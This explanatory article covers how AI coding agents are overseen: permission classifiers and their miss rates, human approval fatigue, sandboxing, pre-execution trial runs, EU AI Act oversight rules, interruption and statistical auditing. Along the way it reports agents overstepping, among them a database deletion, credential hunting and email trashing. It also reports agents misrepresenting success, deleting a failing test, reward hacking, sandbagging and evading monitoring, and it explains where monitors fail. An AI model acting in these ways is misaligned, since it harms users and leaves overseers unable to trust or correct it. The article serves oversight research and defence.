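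In one of Anthropic's examples of an overeager action, an agent fails to log in and starts searching for other credentials. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database ran in a different program but began in much the same way.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. Anthropic published these results in March:

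| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through some of the dangerous actions the first stage caught. Anthropic accepted this because frequent false alarms would make the system hard to use. Of 200 harmless actions requiring a check, the first stage alone would wrongly block 17, and the two stages together would block about one.

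Most blocks may still be false alarms. If one checked action in a thousand were dangerous, the classifier would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones out of every 10,000 it checked. But after a false alarm, a coding agent usually needs to make only one more attempt.

The 17% rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to the agent overwriting the project's shared history.

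Anthropic hasn't published how much time the check adds to each action. Its launch announcement said there might be a small effect, and the documentation describes one extra exchange with the server. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed their own similar AI approver. Its median decision took 3.2 seconds, and one in 20 took more than 6.4 seconds. At 3.2 seconds each, 200 checks would add about 11 minutes to a task, but nobody would have to be at the keyboard. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

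### When a person takes over again

One block doesn't stop the agent. The user gets a notification and can approve the blocked action so the agent can retry it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Users can't change these thresholds.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would get 20 false blocks in about 5,000 harmless checked actions. These errors aren't independent, because an agent often tries several versions of the same step and the classifier lacks the same information each time. If they were independent, three in a row would almost never happen. According to the documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier doesn't have enough information about the user's systems.

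These thresholds catch an agent that keeps attempting actions the classifier blocks. They don't catch the 17% of overeager actions that the classifier missed, because people are told only about blocked actions. Bank staff are in the same position when fraud software fails to flag a scam.

Escalation also requires a person to be available. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run when the run reached either threshold. It now blocks the action and lets the agent continue with the rest of its work, which is more convenient but means nobody looks into why the agent kept getting blocked. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

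Some users keep certain decisions for themselves. Vorwerck describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who forbid the most dangerous commands outright. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people, and an engineer at Gusto switches it off when working on live infrastructure.

A firm limit is better written as a rule, because the classifier enforces an instruction given in conversation, such as "don't push", only while the instruction remains in the text it receives. Context compaction can remove it, as Summer Yue said happened when OpenClaw began trashing her email.

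People can make the wrong decision even when they are asked about an action that needs review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading someone's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

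People who had to approve each of 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far. In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and left the other ten, including all seven that went too far, for people to review. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven. Reviewing fewer actions saved time (120 seconds in total, compared with 142) but didn't make people more careful, although 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue.

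Some of these approvals weren't really mistakes. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many may have welcomed it. That explanation is less plausible for the 41% of the second group who approved reading the bank transactions.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could have settled most decisions this way, but 81% of the rules they chose were "ask". They blocked only about 40% of the seven actions, mostly because they approved the rest when asked. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so its lower score is weaker evidence than a fully randomised comparison would be.

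### People and the classifier on the same commands

For its August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless, because only the displayed text had changed.

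The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

| | Person rejected it | Person approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That is six more than the classifier alone would have stopped, but it would have required a prompt for every action. People might help more in doubtful cases, where the right answer depends on something only the user knows.

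The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. If people don't expect danger or can't recognise it, showing them fewer prompts would help less than if fatigue were the main cause.

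The testers had less to lose than a developer whose own database is at risk, which probably made them less careful. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The 13.6% is a poor estimate for an engineer who deliberately turns on manual approval before touching a live system. Anthropic itself wrote in March that replacing careful manual review with auto mode was arguably a step backwards.

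Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because users choose the mode. If they tend to choose manual approval for risky work, as the Gusto engineer does, such harm will be more common in manual sessions even if the reviewers are good.

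Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks designed to find its weaknesses. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

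### Why an independent test found 81% misses

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) got a far worse result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. In April they gave Claude Code 128 requests that were deliberately vague about what the agent was allowed to touch or how much damage was acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%).

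Part of the gap comes from what each test counted. Auto mode's rules approved 36.8% of the 253 actions without sending them to the classifier. The classifier missed 70.3% on the 160 actions it reviewed.

The rest of the gap probably comes from how difficult the cases were. Anthropic took its 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Because someone had noticed each of these actions, they may have been easier to recognise than those that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues instead wrote requests that made the user's aim clear but left the limits unclear. They say their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure.

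Of the actions it reviewed, the classifier blocked 29.7% of those that exceeded the user's authority and 31.9% of those that didn't, so a block gave almost no information about whether an action was acceptable. Making the classifier stricter wouldn't fix this, because it would block more of both kinds. The classifier needs to know what the user wanted, and the easiest way to find out is to ask the user one specific question before the agent starts.

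Neither figure is auto mode's general miss rate, which depends on how many real requests are as vague as the ones in this test. Neither test measured that share. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier and moved it to a newer model since the April test, so the current version may do better.

In October, Wu and colleagues ran a broader test with 682 programming tasks in which a careless agent would cause harm. Agents caused harm in 19.7% of the tasks when no approval was required and in 14.8% with auto mode, about a quarter less. However, they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier instead of Anthropic's own model, and ran auto mode inside Claude Code but the unprotected agent in different software. The result is therefore better evidence of how well auto mode's design works with another model than of how well the actual product works.

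### Trying a command before approving it

An approver that reads only the text of a command often can't tell what the command will do. Wu and colleagues give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can recreate, but in another, whose settings contain a mistake, it deletes the source code and its history.

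The Caper system saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, then runs the agent's command there with the network disconnected. It records which files changed, which sensitive files the command read and which outside addresses it tried to reach. An AI approver compares this report with the user's request. If it approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

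In Claude Code, with the same agent and approver model, replacing the built-in classifier with Caper reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 14.8% to 10.0%. A second test paired each dangerous task with a harmless one that had the same request and command. Without Caper's report on the command's effects, the approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the harmless commands and 84.3% of the dangerous ones. Wu and colleagues built both Caper and the second test, so an outside replication would be useful, but the difference is large enough that evidence about effects very likely helps.

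The trial run adds only about half a second for an approved command. It suits actions whose effects stay on one computer. A payment or an email can't have a trial run, because the trial would actually send it. Caper can record that a command tried to send something, but not what would have happened after it arrived.

### Checking at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs by default in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what commands can reach, with no network access. An automatic reviewer checks only requests that would go beyond the workspace. Claude Code has an optional sandbox, but its auto mode also checks commands that stay inside the project.

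Codex's approach needs fewer reviews, and a mistake by its reviewer can't expose anything that the agent never asked to reach. But actions that cause damage inside the workspace run without review. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because its reviewer would never have seen most of the harms in their tests. A company with good backups of its code might reasonably accept the risk of damage to the workspace.

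Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products, but only on attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic review. Most of that difference comes from the underlying models, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude with no permission checks. The Codex result is better evidence for automatic review, since turning the review on reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly afterwards.

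A person can also approve the plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives Devin, Cognition's coding agent, as an example. The survey found that some other products asked users for permission without giving any context, which left them guessing.

The 39% rejection rate for Claude's plans suggests that people read plans more critically than single commands. But a plan can only cover what the agent expects to do. PocketOS's agent decided to delete a disk partway through routine work, so a reviewer who had approved the original plan would not have seen the deletion in it.

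### What Article 14 requires

The standard for human oversight in Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control critical infrastructure. An ordinary coding agent isn't classed as high-risk, though an agent that ranks job applicants could be.

Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system safely. Oversight measures should be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

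None of this requires a person to approve every action, and an approval prompt wouldn't automatically meet the standard. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. A company whose reviewers approve 97% of requests would need other evidence that they can recognise a bad one. It could get that evidence as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing reviewers a harmless prompt that looks dangerous.

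The Act originally applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as identifying a person in a crowd by their face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, like the face scan that unlocks a phone.

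This is a small form of consensus review, and its value depends on the checkers working separately. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their errors are independent, both will confirm one in a hundred. But two people who look at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake, and a second checker who already knows the first one's answer may repeat it.

The second checker also adds no capacity. Two people who each clear 60 matches an hour could handle almost 120 if they divided the work, but at most 60 if both have to check every match. The Act lets EU or national law waive the two-person check if it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

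## Interrupting agents and auditing samples of their work

A user can also let an agent work without approving each step and stop it if something looks wrong. This takes less attention than answering prompts, but it only helps if the user notices the problem before the damage is complete.

### How experienced users supervise

People seem to move towards this kind of supervision as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

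More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but in a different way. That is plausible, though the comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published in mid-February must have averaged about five or more a day, and were probably unusual from the start. They may also give Claude harder tasks, which need more correction.

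Most interruptions don't seem to be emergencies. In a sample of 500,000 of them, 32% were to correct Claude or supply missing technical information, 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because users had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they interrupt about 3% of turns to correct Claude or give it information. Anthropic's figures don't show what share of harmful actions users stopped in time.

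Claude also stops by itself to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 11% of its pauses, it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Nobody has to be watching the screen when the agent asks first. But the agent must recognise that it is unsure, and the one at PocketOS guessed instead of asking.

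Later figures from Anthropic don't show clearly whether people now interrupt agents more or less often. Vorwerck reports longer stretches between interruptions in auto mode, but these probably reflect the missing approval prompts more than any change in how people watch. Since auto mode became the default, beginners also let most actions through, so they may now differ less from experienced users.

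### What an interruption can still save

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute will often come back to finished work. A few turns last far longer, and the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026.

Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to an analysis by Anthropic, and few people will watch a screen for that long. OpenAI researchers use coding agents throughout the day and often run several sessions at once, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

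If a user checks on an agent every ten minutes, a problem that starts at a random moment goes unnoticed for five minutes on average. For the accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in under an hour, a five-minute delay would have cost around $4,000. The stop command also has to work, which it didn't when Summer Yue messaged OpenClaw from her phone.

Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) by customers' agents. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as those that emailed a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 calls would make 1.6 irreversible ones on average, although irreversible calls are presumably concentrated among agents whose job is to send messages or move money.

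The 0.8% is a rough estimate. Claude judged each call without seeing the rest of the customer's system, and it couldn't always tell real actions from tests. Much of the sample also comes from coding agents that repeatedly edit files, which probably lowers the share of irreversible actions. That share is likely to be higher at a company whose agents handle refunds.

People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes counted human involvement where there was none.

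### How OpenAI reviews its agents' sessions

When people can't watch every session, software can review the sessions first. Before the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents but not every training run or other use of a model with tools. It widened the coverage in August, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and now requires monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools and a model at least as capable as Sol. For the stronger Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools, which would include an internal coding agent.

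Software sends suspicious activity for more thorough automated investigation before people see it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing concerning activity.

If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, an alert pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Once someone decides to stop a job, a central system halts the model's output within 35 seconds, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The output also stops if the central system fails.

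If everyone meets these targets, the agent stops about an hour after the software first flags the problem. In the OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, two and a half hours passed between the start of human review and the stop. The new rule should shorten this stage because reviewers now need to agree only if they want the work to continue. Community Notes has the opposite default, since a post stays as it was when people disagree.

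The new default will sometimes interrupt harmless research. The hour starts only when the software flags something, so an agent whose behaviour looks normal for a day has an extra day to act.

Some problems are visible only across a whole session. A search for a password and a later command that uses it may each look reasonable alone but together show that an agent has gone beyond its task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described new kinds of failure in a model trained for long tasks, which the tests before its internal release had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring limited access, it added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more visibility and control.

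### The chance that a sample catches something

Reviewing every session is expensive. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and a close reading can cost much more. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe how METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of words or word fragments long, and METR spent roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript, on AI models to analyse the evidence.

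A company with millions of routine sessions can audit a sample instead. Suppose auditors select each action with probability s, and recognise a bad action they have selected with probability d. They catch any given bad action with probability sd, and miss it with probability 1 − sd. If the outcomes are independent, they miss all of n bad actions with probability (1 − sd)^n. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

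1 − (1 − sd)^n

The table uses d = 0.8.

| Bad actions | Audit 5% | Audit 20% | Audit everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| 10 | 34% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 25 | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If auditors review 5% of an agent's actions and have a 4% chance of catching each bad one, the first bad action they catch will be the 25th on average (1/0.04 = 25). Half the time, they will catch one by the 17th.

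If an agent deletes a company's only copy of its data, auditors have only one bad action to find. Assuming they recognize 80% of the bad actions they review, a 5% sample gives them a 4% chance of finding the deletion. Auditing every action would raise that chance to 80%, but it wouldn't recover the data.

When an agent repeats a fault, finding it once can prevent every later occurrence. Suppose an agent sends the wrong invoice to ten customers a day. A 5% sample catches the first wrong invoice after two and a half days on average. If the auditors take another day to report it and someone then fixes the cause, about 35 customers will have received a wrong invoice. Without an audit, 3,650 customers would receive one in a year. If the auditors only corrected the invoices they found, they would help 4% of those customers.

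In this example, doubling the sample to 10% would save a day and a quarter. Reporting the result within an hour instead of a day would save almost as much without anyone reading more invoices. The example assumes that the auditors look for a cause as soon as they find one wrong invoice. If they dismiss it as a one-off, they may have to find a second or third before anyone fixes the fault.

### Measuring how often agents go wrong

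An audit can also estimate how often a fault occurs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, reports on 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of the sessions and evaded monitoring in a similar share. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it couldn't get to work.

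The margin of error on a 2% rate is about 0.3 percentage points either way for a random sample of 8,600 sessions, and about 1.2 points for a sample of 500. These margins depend almost entirely on how many sessions the auditors read, not how many exist, so a company with ten million sessions needs no larger sample than one with a hundred thousand. Zhang's sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own work, so the 2% may not hold for coding agents in general.

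Auditors' mistakes can matter more than sample size. Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on logs that people had labelled. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a high score, and around 80% of sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. The sandbagging was typically staged by telling the model to sabotage the task and then editing those instructions out of its reasoning, so natural cases could be easier or harder to catch. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to classify the logs.

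Suppose an auditor this accurate reads 1,000 sessions, of which 20 are bad. It flags 16 of the bad sessions and 49 of the 980 good ones. Someone who checks all 65 flags will find that three quarters of them are false, and will still miss four bad sessions.

Someone who only wants the overall rate is in a better position, because the errors can be subtracted. If f is the false-alarm rate, the true rate is

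(share flagged − f) / (d − f)

In the example, this is (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 2%. Hall and Thompson likewise find AI auditors extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not yet suitable when catching nearly every case is very important.

The correction works only if the estimates of the auditor's error rates are accurate. If the false-alarm rate were 6%, the same 65 flags would imply a true rate of 0.7%, about a third of the first estimate. To estimate those error rates, people have to read random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged sessions.

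### Auditing risky actions more often

Auditors can sample some kinds of action more heavily than others. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 80 of them irreversible (the 0.8% that Anthropic found), and its auditors can review 500. If they sample evenly, they review 5% of all actions. If they first review all 80 irreversible actions, they still have time for 420 of the other 9,920, or 4.2%.

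With d = 0.8, the chance of catching a given bad action rises from 4% to 80% if the action is irreversible, and falls only from 4% to 3.4% otherwise. Catching a bad action late can still prevent a repeat.

This works only if the company can tell in advance which actions are risky. A system that relied on the agent's own description would have classified the PocketOS deletion as routine work in a test environment. The type of command and the access it needs are better indicators of risk. Auditors should also keep reviewing a random sample of apparently harmless actions, since that is the only way to discover that the risk categories are wrong.

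A weighted sample gives a misleading overall rate unless the auditors correct for the weighting. Suppose that, out of 10,000 actions, they review all 80 irreversible ones and 420 of the other 9,920. They find eight bad actions among the 80 and four among the 420, which is 12 out of 500, or 2.4%. But each of the 420 represents nearly 24 actions, so the four imply about 94 bad ones among the 9,920. Adding the other eight gives about 102 in 10,000, or 1%, before allowing for bad actions that the auditors reviewed but failed to recognise.

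### When many agents share a fault

The formula assumes that the auditors' successes and failures are independent. Random selection guarantees part of this, because even if fifty bad actions have the same cause, choosing one of them for the sample doesn't change the chance of choosing another.

Recognising them is different. If a thousand agents run on the same model and misread the same instruction in the same way, an auditor that fails to see the problem once will probably fail every time. In the extreme case, the auditor either recognises all of the bad actions it reads, with probability d, or none of them. The chance of a catch becomes

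d × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

If a reviewer can recognize 80% of faults (d = 0.8) and always misses the rest, a 5% sample has a 74% chance of catching a fault that an agent repeats fifty times. The chance would be 87% if the reviewer had an independent 80% chance of recognizing the fault at each check. More bad actions or a larger sample can't raise the chance above 80%. One fault in five is never detected, so the average of 25 bad actions before the first catch, which assumes independent checks, no longer applies.

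AI auditors may share the blind spots of the agents they check, just as AI raters may share the blind spots of AI note writers. METR warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. Adding a second AI auditor from another developer, or a human auditor, would probably help more than auditing a larger sample.

Detection may also get worse over time. Frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If the detection rate d fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the first catch with a 5% sample would move, on average, from the 25th bad action to the 50th, even if errors were independent.

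Independence also fails if auditors select whole sessions and the bad actions are all in one of them. If fifty bad actions are spread over fifty sessions, a 5% sample has an 87% chance of catching at least one. If all fifty are in the same session, the chance is at most 5%, because auditors have only a 5% chance of selecting that session. They can reduce this problem by reading short extracts from many sessions, but may then miss behaviour that only a full session reveals.

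A shared fault can also affect every agent at once. Suppose an update makes each of a thousand agents delete the wrong folder during a cleanup job at midnight. A 5% sample the next morning will contain about fifty of these deletions, so an auditor that can recognise the fault will almost certainly find it, but all thousand folders will already be gone. The company can limit the damage by giving the update to ten agents first and auditing everything they do that night before updating the rest. If the auditor has an 80% chance of recognising the fault, the company has an 80% chance of losing ten folders instead of a thousand.
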